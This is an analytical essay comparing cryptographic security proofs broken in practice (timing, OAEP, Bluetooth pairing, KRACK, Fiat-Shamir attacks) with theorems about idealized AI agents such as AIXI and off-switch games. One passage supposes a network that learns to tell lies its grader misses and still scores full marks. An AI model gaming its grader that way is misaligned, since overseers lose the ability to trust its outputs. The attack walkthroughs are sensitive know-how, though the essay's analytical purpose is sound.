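# Do Proofs About Idealized AI Agents Hold for Trained Networks? The Argument from Cryptography

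## What a proof about an idealized system says about a real one

In cryptography, a security proof is a mathematical argument that a system, such as an encryption scheme, withstands a stated class of attacks if certain assumptions hold. Attackers have broken a number of systems that had such proofs, often without anyone finding a mistake in the mathematics. In those cases, the real system differed from the abstract one that the proof described.

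AI safety research has similar theorems about idealized agents, which are decision-makers that exist as mathematical definitions and not as trained programs. The best known are about AIXI, an agent with unlimited computing power that can learn any computable environment; quantilizers, which choose at random among their better options instead of taking the best one; utility indifference, a way of adjusting an agent's goals so that it has no motive to resist shutdown; and off-switch games, in which an agent that is unsure what a human wants has reason to let the human switch it off. Today's leading AI systems are trained neural networks, whose behaviour comes from adjusting numerical weights on data and rewards. It is not obvious that theorems about idealized agents hold for these networks, and cryptographers have dealt with the same kind of doubt for decades.

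### The parts of a security proof

Koblitz and Menezes (2019) write in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* that a security proof has four parts: a description of the protocol, a definition of the attacker, a set of explicit assumptions, and the proof itself. In *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, Ciampi (2023) teaches students a small encryption scheme that has all four.

Alice and Bob share a secret key k, a short string of random bits. Alice wants to send Bob a message m longer than the key. She feeds k into a generator G, a fixed, public procedure that stretches it to the length of m. She then combines the result with m bit by bit using exclusive-or (written ⊕), which gives 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ. The ciphertext is c = G(k) ⊕ m. Bob computes the same G(k) and combines it with c in the same way, which cancels G(k) and leaves m.

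Cryptographers define the attacker through a game. The attacker picks two messages of equal length. Alice flips a coin to choose one, encrypts it under a fresh key and gives the attacker the ciphertext. The attacker then guesses which message she encrypted. Blind guessing wins half the time. The scheme counts as secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing time wins with probability above 1/2 + ε, where ε becomes negligible as the key gets longer. These rules make up the security model, which specifies what an attacker can see, do and aim for.

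The assumption is that G is pseudorandom, meaning no efficient test can distinguish its output from truly random bits with more than a negligible advantage ε. Ciampi points out that current techniques cannot produce a proof without some assumption of this kind.

The proof is a reduction that turns any successful attacker into a successful test of G, and by assumption, no such test exists. The test receives a string y and has to work out whether y is random or came from G. It plays Alice's part in the game, using y in place of G(k), and answers "came from G" whenever the attacker guesses correctly.

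- If y is truly random, the scheme is the one-time pad, the oldest provably secure cipher. For any message and any ciphertext exactly one y connects them, namely y = m ⊕ c, so every ciphertext is equally likely whatever the message was, as a textbook chapter, Joy of Cryptography's *One-Time Pad and the Provable Security Mindset*, shows. The attacker learns nothing and wins exactly half the time.
- If y came from G, the attacker faces the actual scheme and wins with its usual probability p.

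The test therefore outputs "came from G" with probability 1/2 in one case and p in the other. By assumption, these probabilities differ by at most ε, so p is at most 1/2 + ε, as claimed.

According to Ciampi, Alice's scheme can now fail in only two ways: someone finds a weakness in G, or the definition of the attacker was too weak. The second covers many cases. For example, if Alice uses the same key for two messages, anyone who combines the ciphertexts with ⊕ cancels G(k) and obtains m₁ ⊕ m₂, which may be enough to reconstruct both messages. The theorem is still true, because its game contained only one encryption per key. Joy of Cryptography lists other things that the simple one-time pad game implicitly rules out: tampering with the ciphertext on its way to Bob, seeing how many clock cycles the encryption took, and measuring how many watts the processor drew. Running time and power use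 are examples of side channels, routes by which a real device reveals information that its abstract description does not include.

So the conclusion of a security proof is always conditional. Koblitz and Menezes call "provable security" an oxymoron if "proof" is supposed to carry the certainty it has in geometry. They still think the proofs are worth having, because a proof rules out whole categories of attack and lets testers concentrate on the rest. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, argue that a proof applies to a formal model of the system, so no observation of the real machine can refute it, and for the same reason the proof alone cannot establish anything about the real machine. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, quote the philosopher A. J. Ayer making a similar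 point about geometry: "if anything can be brought under the definitions, it will also satisfy the theorems." Finding out whether a given thing does come under the definitions requires observation.

### What a theorem about an idealized agent looks like

The standard setting has an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent sends out an action, the environment returns an observation and often a reward, and the cycle repeats. A utility function U assigns a number to every outcome, and the agent has a probability for each outcome given each action. The expected utility of an action a is the average of U weighted by those probabilities:

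EU(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

The idealized agent takes whichever action has the highest value. Suppose a delivery robot assigns 10 to a parcel arriving on time, 4 to a late one and 0 to a lost one. A short route that delivers on time with probability 0.7 and otherwise loses the parcel is worth 7. A longer route that delivers on time with probability 0.6 and late otherwise is worth 6 + 1.6 = 7.6, so the robot takes the longer route.

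One of the simplest possible safety theorems concerns a robot that maximizes expected utility. Suppose its designers assign a utility of −1 to every outcome in which it has crossed a railway line, and 0 or more to every other outcome. Then the robot never chooses to cross if another action is available. Crossing has an expected utility of −1. Every other action leads only to outcomes worth 0 or more, so its expected utility is at least 0, and the robot prefers it whatever the probabilities are. This is a guarantee in the sense used here, meaning a safety property that holds whenever the stated assumptions do.

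This short argument makes three assumptions that are easy to overlook. The robot maximizes exactly, its utility function is the one the designers wrote down, and it ends up across the line only by selecting the action "cross", never because a lorry pushes it or someone alters its memory. The third is an instance of the agent-environment boundary, the assumption that an agent affects the world only through listed actions and is affected only through listed observations. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents "dualistic" and compares them to a person playing a video game, who touches the game only through the controller and sees it only on the screen. A real machine is part of the world it acts on, and *Embedded Agency* describes how several theoretical guarantees fail once an agent has to fit inside its own environment.

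In the encryption game, the attacker can be any efficient program, while Alice's behaviour is fixed, and a programmer can write software that carries out her steps one by one. The robot theorem likewise allows any probabilities and fixes the agent. The theorem depends on the description of the agent, but nobody writes a trained network to follow a description like that.

### How a trained network is made

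A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its behaviour depends on a very large number of weights, which start out random. In pretraining, an algorithm goes through a very large amount of text, compares the model's predictions with the token that came next, and adjusts each weight slightly to make that token more probable. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes two further stages, finetuning on labelled examples and reinforcement learning on outputs that people or programs have ranked. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want.

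The reward determines how the weights change during training, but the finished network computes its outputs using the weights, not the reward. Nothing in the training procedure requires the weights to contain a utility function or to calculate expected utilities. A network might still come to behave much like a maximizer, but whether it does is an empirical question. Whether the robot theorem applies depends on the answer, because a network with no definite U fails to meet the theorem's first two assumptions.

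In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, describes training a model as closer to "growing" something than to "building" it. He reports that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations or "personas" from pretraining. On his account, later training mostly selects among those personas and does less to install a single new goal.

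### The abstraction gap

The abstraction gap is the difference between the system a theorem describes and the system that actually runs.

Let L be the set of concrete systems in full detail, such as chips with their heat and timing, or networks with all their weights. Let H be the set of high-level descriptions, such as "reveals nothing about the message" or "maximizes U". A map A from L to H sends each concrete system to the description that is true of it. A designer starts with a description h and wants a concrete system x for which A(x) = h, which requires inverting A. No designer has A, so the designer instead inverts a working model of the world, a map F from L to H that leaves some details out or gets them wrong. This yields a system x with F(x) = h, but once deployed, x behaves according to A(x), and nothing ensures that A(x) = h. The designer can understand every component of x perfectly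 and still be wrong about what x does in its surroundings.

For an encryption chip, F might include inputs and outputs but not time. The chip then satisfies F(x) = "reveals nothing" even though its running time reveals the key. Jon's 2017 post to a cryptography mailing list, *Security proofs prove non-failproof*, gives the everyday example of an unpickable lock fitted to a glass door. A passer-by can see enough through the glass to have the right key cut.

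The gap has a different source in trained networks. The chip's designers knew which algorithm they were implementing, whereas a network's developers search for weights that do well on training scores and tests, so those scores and tests play the role of F. If the developers want an honest model but the grader misses some lies, an honest network and one that tells only those lies both get full marks. F therefore classifies both as honest, and more training against the same grader does not separate them.

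### The argument from cryptography

With these pieces in place, the argument that theorems about idealized agents fail for trained networks runs as follows.

1. A security proof supports its conclusion only for systems and attackers that match its description, definitions and assumptions.
2. Attackers have broken real cryptosystems whose proofs were mathematically correct, because the system or the attacker differed from the one in the proof.
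3. Theorems about idealized agents are conditional in the same way.
4. Trained networks break at least one assumption of each of these theorems.
5. A broken assumption can destroy the guarantee altogether instead of weakening it a little.
6. Nobody can yet repair the damage in either of the ways cryptographers have tried, which are to put the missing physical details into the theory and to check that the running code matches its description.

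Conclusion: theorems about idealized agents give no guarantee about trained networks.

People who find this argument persuasive may have either of two claims in mind. The weaker claim is that a guarantee does not transfer to a network until someone has checked the assumptions. This claim needs only the first and third premises and is hard to reject. It applies even to research programmes designed to provide guarantees. *Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) objects that the resulting guarantees remain conditional on the chosen specification and world model. The objection is correct, but a conditional guarantee can still be useful. Murray and van Oorschot cite a remark that the value of a formal guarantee is that it "concentrates [remaining] doubt on the assumptions", which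 at least gives engineers a list of assumptions to check.

For AI agents, it is not even settled which assumptions a proof should rest on. Cryptographers can assume that factoring large numbers is hard, and designers of secure computers can assume that an attacker cannot tamper with a core of hardware and software. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) finds it unclear what the corresponding assumption would be for an AI agent. Villa and colleagues have written cryptographic games for AI systems, but their framework takes the definition of a helpful and harmless answer as given.

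The strong form of the argument is that trained networks are so unlike idealized agents that we can learn nothing about them from the theory. This does not follow from the six premises, because a theorem's conclusion may still hold, exactly or nearly, when one of its assumptions is false. Herley and van Oorschot borrow an example from the economist Milton Friedman: the formula for a body falling in a vacuum is accurate enough for a brick falling through air but not for a feather, although its assumption is false for both. The strong form therefore needs a seventh premise, that the theorems do not help anyone predict how networks behave or decide how to build them.

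Amodei comes close to asserting it. He writes that practice has "diverged from the simple theoretical model" in which an AI system pursues one narrow goal in a clean, consequentialist way, and that over a decade of work with real systems has left him somewhat skeptical of "this overly theoretical mode of thinking". But he is criticizing an informal argument that training inevitably produces power-seeking, not a particular theorem, and he finds a more moderate version of the worry plausible. The essay is therefore good evidence that networks differ from the idealized picture (premise 4), but weaker evidence that the picture is useless.

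Each premise needs its own kind of evidence. The evidence for premise 2 is the record of broken cryptosystems, which comes next. *Securing the Standards*, for instance, traces vulnerabilities in several former candidates for a US encryption standard to mismatches between the models' abstract components and the implemented ones. The report then tests premises 3 and 4 one theorem at a time, using results on AIXI, quantilizers, utility indifference and off-switch games.

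Premise 5 depends on how much error a theorem can absorb, and the robot shows that this varies with the kind of error. If the robot misjudges each expected utility by less than 0.5, it still never chooses to cross the railway line, because the true values are at least 1 apart. This is graceful degradation, in which a small error reduces safety little or not at all. But if training has left the robot with a utility function that ranks crossing slightly above everything else, it crosses every time. A guarantee is knife-edge if even a slight error of some relevant kind can destroy it, and the chapter on approximate assumptions asks which of the agent theorems are like that. Premise 6 depends on whether either of cryptography's two repairs, leakage models and verified code, has a counterpart for networks. Premise 7, which only the strong form needs, must be weighed against the observed behaviour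 of trained models and the argument that idealized theory is still a useful guide to design.

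## How cryptosystems with security proofs were broken

A real system with a correct security proof can still be broken because the proof leaves out something the attacker can observe, replaces a complicated object with a simpler one, omits an event that happens in practice, or assumes a component behaves ideally. Separately, some published theorems have turned out to be false.

### Running time and error messages

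Two of the oldest public-key methods, RSA and Diffie-Hellman, rely on the same calculation. A device holding a secret number x receives a number y and computes R = y^x mod n, the remainder after dividing y^x by n. Nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to work out x from y, n and R when the numbers are large enough. *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) showed that x can become easy to find if an attacker also knows how long each calculation took.

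A simple device goes through x one bit at a time, keeping a running value that starts at 1. If the current bit is 1, the device multiplies the running value by y. Whether the bit is 0 or 1, it then squares the running value and moves on to the next bit. The time each multiplication takes varies slightly with the numbers involved. An attacker who has timed the device on many values of y and already knows the first few bits of x can find the next bit as follows.

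1. For each y, the attacker repeats the device's calculation up to the unknown bit, which gives the running value at that point.
2. The attacker guesses that the next bit is 1, works out how long the next step would take for each y, and subtracts that from the measured total. The attacker then does the same for a guess of 0.
3. The attacker compares how much the adjusted times vary from one y to another. A correct guess removes a real source of variation. An incorrect guess subtracts the time of a calculation the device never did, which adds variation.
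4. The attacker keeps the guess with the smaller variance and goes on to the next bit.

If every step contributes a variance of V, a correct guess lowers the total variance by V and an incorrect one raises it by V. After one wrong bit, all the attacker's later running values are wrong and further guesses don't reduce the variance, so the attacker can detect the mistake and go back to try again.

Kocher tested the idea on a 120-MHz Pentium running a standard cryptographic library. A full calculation took about 420 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of only 0.235 milliseconds. With 250 measurements, the comparison still favoured the correct step over an incorrect one in about 88% of trials.

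Adding random delays does not help much, because the attacker can average them out with more measurements. Kocher preferred a defence called blinding, in which the device multiplies y by a secret random number before the calculation and corrects the result afterwards. The attacker then no longer knows which running values to simulate. Kocher noted that even blinding does not provably prevent timing attacks.

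The attack did not refute any theorem. Finding x from y, n and R alone is as hard as before, but the attacker had one more number to work with. The systems Kocher studied relied on hard problems more than on complete security proofs, so the attack is only indirect evidence that proofs fail in practice. A 2001 attack on RSA-OAEP is more direct evidence.

In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke the older message format in the RSA standard by sending a server about a million altered ciphertexts and observing its responses. *How to Encrypt Properly with RSA* (Pointcheval, 2002) describes OAEP, a way of scrambling a message before encrypting it with RSA, as the natural successor because it came with a strong guarantee against attackers who can submit ciphertexts of their choice. But Manger, in *A Chosen Ciphertext Attack on RSA Optimal Asymmetric Encryption Padding (OAEP)*, recovered messages encrypted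 with OAEP using about 1,100 queries.

RSA encrypts a number m as c = m^e mod n, where e and n are public. The standard requires the scrambled message to start with a zero byte, so m is always below a known bound B. The receiving software decrypts, checks that the result is below B, unscrambles it, and then checks for tampering. Software that follows the standard reports the same error whichever check fails. Manger assumed an attacker who can still tell the two failures apart, and so learns from each query whether the decrypted number is below B.

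The attacker has captured c and wants m. Multiplying c by f^e gives a ciphertext that decrypts to f × m, because f^e × m^e = (f × m)^e. So the attacker can ask whether 2m is below B, then 4m, then 8m. If 4m is below B and 8m is not, m lies between B/8 and B/4. With larger and more carefully chosen multipliers, each answer cuts the remaining range roughly in half, until only one number is left. The attack takes about 1,100 queries for a 1024-bit key and about 2,200 for a 2048-bit key.

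Manger listed several ways in which software could reveal which check had failed. A programmer might spell one of the two error messages differently, or the system might record the details in a log. Timing could also reveal it, because the attacker can attach extra parameters of any length, and many programs would process these only after the first check. Manger remarked that with ten megabytes of parameters, the attacker could time the responses with a wristwatch.

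Victor Shoup found a gap in OAEP's original proof that had gone unnoticed for seven years, and other cryptographers then proved the result for RSA with a different argument. But Manger's attack did not use this gap, and it works just as well against software covered by the repaired theorem. The theorem assumes that an attacker learns nothing from a rejected ciphertext except that it was rejected. Ignoring the first byte would have closed the leak, but it would also have invalidated the proof.

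### Curve points without coordinates

Two Bluetooth devices "pair" by agreeing on a secret key over the air. In one common mode, each device displays a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. *Comparison-Based Key Exchange and the Security of the Numeric Comparison Mode* (Lindell, 2009) gave a "rigorous proof" that this mode is secure, under suitable assumptions about the cryptographic functions. *Breaking the Bluetooth Pairing* (Biham and Neumann, 2019) presented an attack on this mode that worked on most of the devices then on sale.

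The devices use points on an elliptic curve, which are pairs (x, y) satisfying y² = x³ + ax + b modulo a large prime. Adding any two points gives a third. Alice's device picks a secret whole number s and sends S = sP, the sum of s copies of a public point P. Bob's device picks its own secret whole number t and sends T = tP. Alice's device computes sT and Bob's computes tS. Both equal stP, which an eavesdropper cannot feasibly calculate.

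An attacker positioned between the devices could replace S and T with other points. The six-digit numbers are meant to reveal this, because each device calculates its number from the points it sent and received. In Lindell's proof, the points are elements of an abstract group, which can be added but have no coordinates, and the displayed number depends on the whole of S and T. But real devices calculated the number from the x-coordinates alone, and Biham and Neumann exploited this difference.

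1. Alice's device sends S = (x₁, y₁), and the attacker changes it to (x₁, 0) on the way. The attacker likewise changes Bob's T = (x₂, y₂) to (x₂, 0).
2. Both displays show the same number, because x₁ and x₂ have not changed, and the owner confirms the pairing.
3. The point (x₁, 0) is not on the Bluetooth curve. Bob's device does not notice, because the formulas for adding points never use b. In effect it is now calculating on another curve with the same a and a different b.
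4. On any such curve, the negative of a point is its mirror image across the x-axis. The point (x₁, 0) is its own mirror image, so adding it to itself gives the group's zero element. An even number of copies therefore adds up to zero, and an odd number adds up to (x₁, 0) again.
5. Bob's device adds up t copies and gets zero if t is even. Alice's device gets zero if s is even.

Because s and t are random, both are even in a quarter of attempts. When they are, the two devices share a key that the attacker knows. Otherwise, the pairing fails. An attacker who also intercepts the devices' later confirmation messages can raise the success rate to 50%, far above the one in a million that the designers had aimed for.

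Lindell's theorem is true of the protocol in the proof. Koblitz and Menezes calculate that the displayed numbers would have differed with probability 0.999999 in that protocol, so the owner would have rejected the pairing. Fischlin and Sanina (2021), in *Cryptographic Analysis of the Bluetooth Secure Connection Protocol Suite*, confirm that the protocol in the proof differs from the Bluetooth standard and describe a second difference. The proof assumes that devices choose new secret numbers for every pairing, while the standard lets them reuse old ones.

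To prevent the attack, a device only has to check that the received coordinates satisfy the curve equation and reject the point if they do not. The Bluetooth specification had already suggested this check as one of several optional precautions against an older attack, but most manufacturers chose instead to replace their keys regularly, which does not stop the new attack. Vendors have since patched their products, and the specification has changed.

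### A key installed twice

WPA2 is a security protocol for Wi-Fi. A laptop and a router that share a password exchange four messages, called the handshake, to agree on a temporary key for encrypting their traffic. In 2005 He and colleagues published a proof that the handshake produces a secret key even if an attacker can tamper with the messages. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) recounts that other proofs covered the encryption, provided that no nonce, a number a device should use only once with a given key, ever repeats. For more than a decade, the only known attack on the handshake was guessing the password.

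In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found an attack. The laptop encrypts each message with a stream of bits that it calculates from the key and a nonce, which it increases by one every time. The same key and nonce always produce the same stream, so using a pair twice is the same mistake Alice made when she reused her key. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) explains how the attack makes the laptop use a pair twice.

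1. The laptop receives the third message of the handshake, installs the key, sets the nonce to 0 and sends the fourth message as confirmation.
2. An attacker between the laptop and the router blocks the confirmation. Meanwhile the laptop starts sending encrypted data.
3. The router concludes that its third message got lost and sends it again, as the standard prescribes.
4. The laptop installs the same key a second time and resets the nonce to 0. Its next messages reuse nonces that it has already used.

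The attacker can now decrypt and replay traffic, and against one of WPA2's three encryption methods can also forge messages in both directions. The attacker never learns the key, so the handshake theorem still holds. The encryption theorem is also true, but its condition about nonces is no longer met. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) points out that researchers had proved each part secure but had proved nothing about the combination. Their models did not include a laptop installing a key it already has, although a lost message is enough to cause this.

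### Hash functions treated as random

A hash function is a public procedure that turns data of any length into a short string that looks random. Many security proofs replace it with a random oracle, an imaginary box that gives a random answer to each new query and the same answer whenever that query is repeated. No real hash function behaves like this, because real ones are fixed programs that anyone can read. Koblitz and Menezes report a suggestion by the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein that this model is best understood as assuming that the attacker makes no use of the hash function's inner workings.

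The Fiat-Shamir transform is one method that relies on random oracles. Suppose a prover wants to convince a verifier that a long program gave a certain output, without the verifier rerunning it. In the interactive version, the prover commits to some values, the verifier replies with a random challenge, and the prover has to answer it. A cheating prover could prepare answers to a few challenges but cannot know which one the verifier will send. The Fiat-Shamir transform removes the interaction by having the prover compute the challenge as a hash of everything sent so far. If the hash function were a random oracle, the prover still could not predict the challenge.

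Cryptographers had long known of protocols that are secure with a random oracle and insecure with every real hash function, but they had designed those protocols to fail. In 2025 Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that the same is true of a class of natural protocols that people use. A real hash function has code, and a cheating prover can put that code inside the program whose output it claims to prove. The program then computes the challenge ahead of time and produces values that pass the check for that challenge, so the verifier accepts a false output. Fenzi's *How to prove more false statements* (2026) extended the attack to another class of protocols, including variants of the well-known proof systems Spartan and Aurora.

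People disagree about how much this threatens deployed systems. *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, calls the situations still "highly contrived" and expects no practical break. Fenzi points out that in modern proof systems an adversary often supplies the program. Both can be right, because the attack works only where the attacker has enough control over the program, and only some systems allow that.

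The theorem about random oracles is still true, but its assumption is harder to meet than the ones that failed in Bluetooth and WPA2, where engineers could change the device. No hash function can make the theorem apply to the protocols that Khovratovich and colleagues attacked, so the protocols have to change. Some theorems about idealized agents also have assumptions that no machine could meet, such as AIXI's unlimited computing power.

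An assumption can be fairly safe to make even if it is always false. Koblitz and Menezes, in an overview last updated in 2021, found no case in more than two decades where the random-oracle assumption had misled anyone about a realistic protocol. That finding no longer holds after the 2025 attack, but the record is still good for an assumption that no real system satisfies. They have less confidence in treating curve points as abstract group elements, as the Bluetooth proof does. They reason that a well-designed hash function has no visible structure for an attacker to exploit, whereas a curve point has two coordinates, and an attacker can change one without changing the other. On this view, the danger of an idealization depends more on whether an attacker can use the detail it omits than on how unrealistic it is.

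### Theorems that were false

Koblitz and Menezes also list ten major security proofs that contained errors, seven of them from the field's most prestigious conferences. Researchers could repair some of these proofs or prove a slightly weaker result, but in other cases there was a real attack on the cryptosystem.

One of the simplest breaks involves a shortcut for checking many RSA signatures at once. A signature s on a message M is valid if s^e mod n equals h(M), the hash of M. To save time, the verifier multiplies all the signatures together, raises the product to the power e, and compares the result with the product of all the hashes. Suppose e = 3 and an attacker wants the verifier to accept M′, a message nobody signed. The attacker replaces one genuine signature s with h(M′) × s and adds three copies of M′ to the list, each with the number 1 as its signature. The cube of the signatures'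 product now contains an extra factor of h(M′)³, and so does the product of the hashes, so the check succeeds. The proof relied on an unstated assumption that all the messages were different, which the definition of security did not require.

Careful readers, or a computer program that checks proofs, could in principle find a mistake like this in the text of the proof. Lindell's reasoning was correct for the protocol it described, so finding the Bluetooth flaw required comparing that description with the standard.

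### What the proofs achieved

These attacks succeeded without solving the hard mathematical problems. Manger did not invert RSA, Biham and Neumann did not work out anyone's secret number, and Vanhoef and Piessens never learned the Wi-Fi key. Koblitz and Menezes credit Brian Snow with observing that a security proof also helps adversaries, because they can avoid wasting effort on attacks the theorem rules out.

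This happened repeatedly to TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that its way of combining encryption with authentication was secure, in a model that left out padding, the filler bytes that bring a message up to a fixed length. Two years later, other researchers decrypted parts of messages by using the server's response time to tell whether it had rejected them for bad padding or for another reason. The 2006 version of TLS removed most of the timing difference, and its designers judged the rest too small to exploit. In 2011 Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton proved a stronger result that included padding, but warned that it might not apply if attackers could tell errors apart. In 2013 AlFardan and Paterson exploited the remaining timing difference. They wrote that their attack did not contradict the 2011 theorem but limited how far it applied in practice.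 The 2018 version of TLS dropped the encryption mode that these attacks exploited.

Proofs have also helped to repair broken systems. Vanhoef and Piessens had only informal arguments for their first WPA2 countermeasures, and in 2018 they found ways around both those and the one the standards body had adopted. Cremers and colleagues then built a model of WPA2 that included retransmitted messages, the laptop's sleep mode and an attacker who can exploit repeated nonces. Without countermeasures, the model reproduced the known attacks. The researchers proved that adding certain countermeasures keeps the keys secret against those attacks and a much larger class of others. Fenzi proved that the affected proof systems can be repaired by making one change. They should derive the first challenge from the generated mathematical statement instead of from the program that generates it.

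Known attacks show that the full set of Bluetooth pairing modes does not reliably authenticate devices, so no one can prove that it does. Fischlin and Sanina instead proved a weaker guarantee, that later connections are secure if no attacker interfered with the first one. Owners who know this can reduce the risk by pairing their devices at home rather than in a crowded café.

Designing a system around a proof can make it weaker. Krawczyk left a validity check out of a key-agreement protocol called HMQV because the proof did not seem to need it. The proof was flawed, and some versions of the protocol were broken by an attack that the check would have prevented. In other cases, designers made protocols more complicated so that their proofs would not need random oracles, and this exposed the protocols to physical attacks that had not worked on the simpler versions.

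### The dispute over provable security

Koblitz and Menezes (2004), in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, started a long debate by writing that the theorem-proof approach of pure mathematics is "of limited relevance" to the security of real systems. Menezes (2012), in *Another Look at Provable Security*, presented the criticism at Eurocrypt, one of the field's main conferences, and stressed the continuing importance of old-fashioned codebreaking and sound engineering. Koblitz and Menezes would also prefer the word "argument" to "proof", because non-specialists who hear "proof" may stop looking for problems. Krawczyk's 2001 paper, for instance, assured readers that current implementations of TLS were safe.

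Koblitz and Menezes also argue that definitions of security go out of date. The standard definition for digital signatures, from 1984, requires that nobody can forge Alice's signature. It does not stop Bob from constructing a new key under which Alice's existing signature counts as his own. Nobody would have had a reason to do this with paper signatures, but in an online lottery Bob could use it to claim Alice's prize. In 2015 researchers found this weakness in a draft protocol for Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that identify websites, and fixed it before launch. Koblitz and Menezes also object to loose reductions, where a proof guarantees much less security than its users assume. They consider leakage-resilient cryptography, which tries to include side channels in the theory, hopeless.

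Defenders of provable security reply that working without rigorous proofs is worse. Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell, in their textbook, and Oded Goldreich credit such proofs with turning cryptography from an art into a science, and consider anything less guesswork. Katz called it "snobbery at its purest" to dismiss the proofs because they fall short of the standards of pure mathematics, and Koblitz and Menezes agree with him on that point. Some of the most prominent defenders concede that the proofs contain too many errors. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway, who invented OAEP, wrote that the field might be approaching "a crisis of rigor", and Shai Halevi partly blamed the habit of publishing in conferences instead of journals.

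Lindell's 2009 paper probably has the best reply, that key-exchange protocols without proofs have often turned out to be vulnerable, sometimes years after their release. The later attack on Bluetooth does not refute this. A list of proven systems that failed cannot show whether proofs help, because it omits the proven systems that stayed secure and the unproven ones that broke. The two RSA message formats offer a rough comparison, with mixed results. Attackers needed about a million queries to break the format without a proof. They needed about 1,100 to break software using OAEP if it revealed which check had failed, but software that kept the two failures indistinguishable had a guarantee that the older format never had.

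## AIXI: an agent outside its environment

AIXI is a mathematical agent that learns to collect reward in any environment a computer program could simulate. Marcus Hutter defined it in 2000 as a formal standard for general intelligence, and much of the later theory of idealized agents builds on it. No computer can run AIXI, so theorems about it can apply to real machines only by approximation.

### How AIXI chooses

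At each step t, AIXI takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which contains an observation and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. Because the environment is unknown, AIXI starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible environment. The possible environments are all the programs p for a universal computer, a machine that can run any program. A program that is ℓ(p) bits long has a weight of 2^(−ℓ(p)), which is the chance of writing exactly that program by tossing a coin for each bit, so shorter programs get more weight.

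For any series of actions and percepts, ξ is the total weight of the programs that fit it:

ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over all p that output e₁…eₘ when given a₁…aₘ

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write out the rule for choosing an action when the agent plans as far as step m. For AIXI it amounts to this:

aₜ = argmax Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

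The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

- ξ weighs each possible history, past and future together. Programs that predicted something other than what AIXI has already seen contribute nothing, which is how AIXI updates on evidence.
- The sum rₜ + … + rₘ is the reward AIXI would collect from now until step m.
- Each Σ averages over the percepts that might come next, and each max picks the best action at a later step, given the percepts up to then.
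- The argmax is the action that gives the highest total now.

Suppose only two programs fit what AIXI has seen, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Under both programs, pulling the left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. Pulling the right lever always gives 0 under the shorter program and 1 under the longer one. With one step left, AIXI pulls the left lever, because its expected reward is 0.5 and the right lever's is 0.2. With n steps left, always pulling left has an expected total reward of 0.5n. Pulling right once shows which program is correct, and AIXI can then use the better lever for the remaining steps. That plan has an expected total reward of 0.8 × 0.5(n − 1) + 0.2n = 0.6n − 0.4, which is more than 0.5n whenever n is above 4. AIXI therefore explores without being separately instructed to, but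 only as much as its prior makes worthwhile.

### Optimality and bad priors

No agent can expect more reward than AIXI if the environment is drawn at random from AIXI's own prior. This nearly restates AIXI's definition, and Hutter's exposition *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* suggests regarding AIXI as optimal "by construction". Hutter also proved that AIXI learns to predict correctly how much reward its own behaviour will bring, but that result does not cover actions AIXI never takes.

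This limitation is serious because the prior depends on the choice of universal computer. A program that is short in one computer's language can be long in another's. When the task is only to predict a sequence, switching computers changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee. They constructed a "dogmatic" prior that can make AIXI stick to almost any behaviour.

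1. Choose any computable policy π, meaning a rule for selecting actions, such as "always pull the left lever".
2. Define an environment ν that behaves just as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but pays 0 forever once the agent deviates. Leike and Hutter call this going to hell.
3. Make a new prior that gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. Every computable environment still has some weight, so the prior still counts as universal.
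4. While AIXI follows π, ν and ξ predict the same percepts. No observation can change their relative weights.
5. Deviating from π pays 0 under ν and at most 1 per step under ξ, so it is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. AIXI follows π for as long as it expects π to pay more than ε.

With ε = 0.1, pulling the right lever is worth at most 0.09 per step, against 0.5 for the left. AIXI never tries the right lever, however many steps remain, even if it would have given a reward of 1 every time. The change to the prior is fairly small. Leike and Hutter calculate that the new computer can run any program written for the old one with about four extra bits.

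Other priors are just as damaging. For an agent with a fixed lifetime, Leike and Hutter built a computer that combines each of AIXI's actions with a random bit by exclusive-or, as in the one-time pad, and passes the result to the program. The probabilities of the percepts are then the same whatever AIXI does, so every policy is optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on running time and program length, from acting at all.

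Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy has this property. If two policies choose different actions after some history, some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the first policy's action and 0 forever otherwise. Another environment rewards the second policy's action instead, so neither policy can dominate the other.

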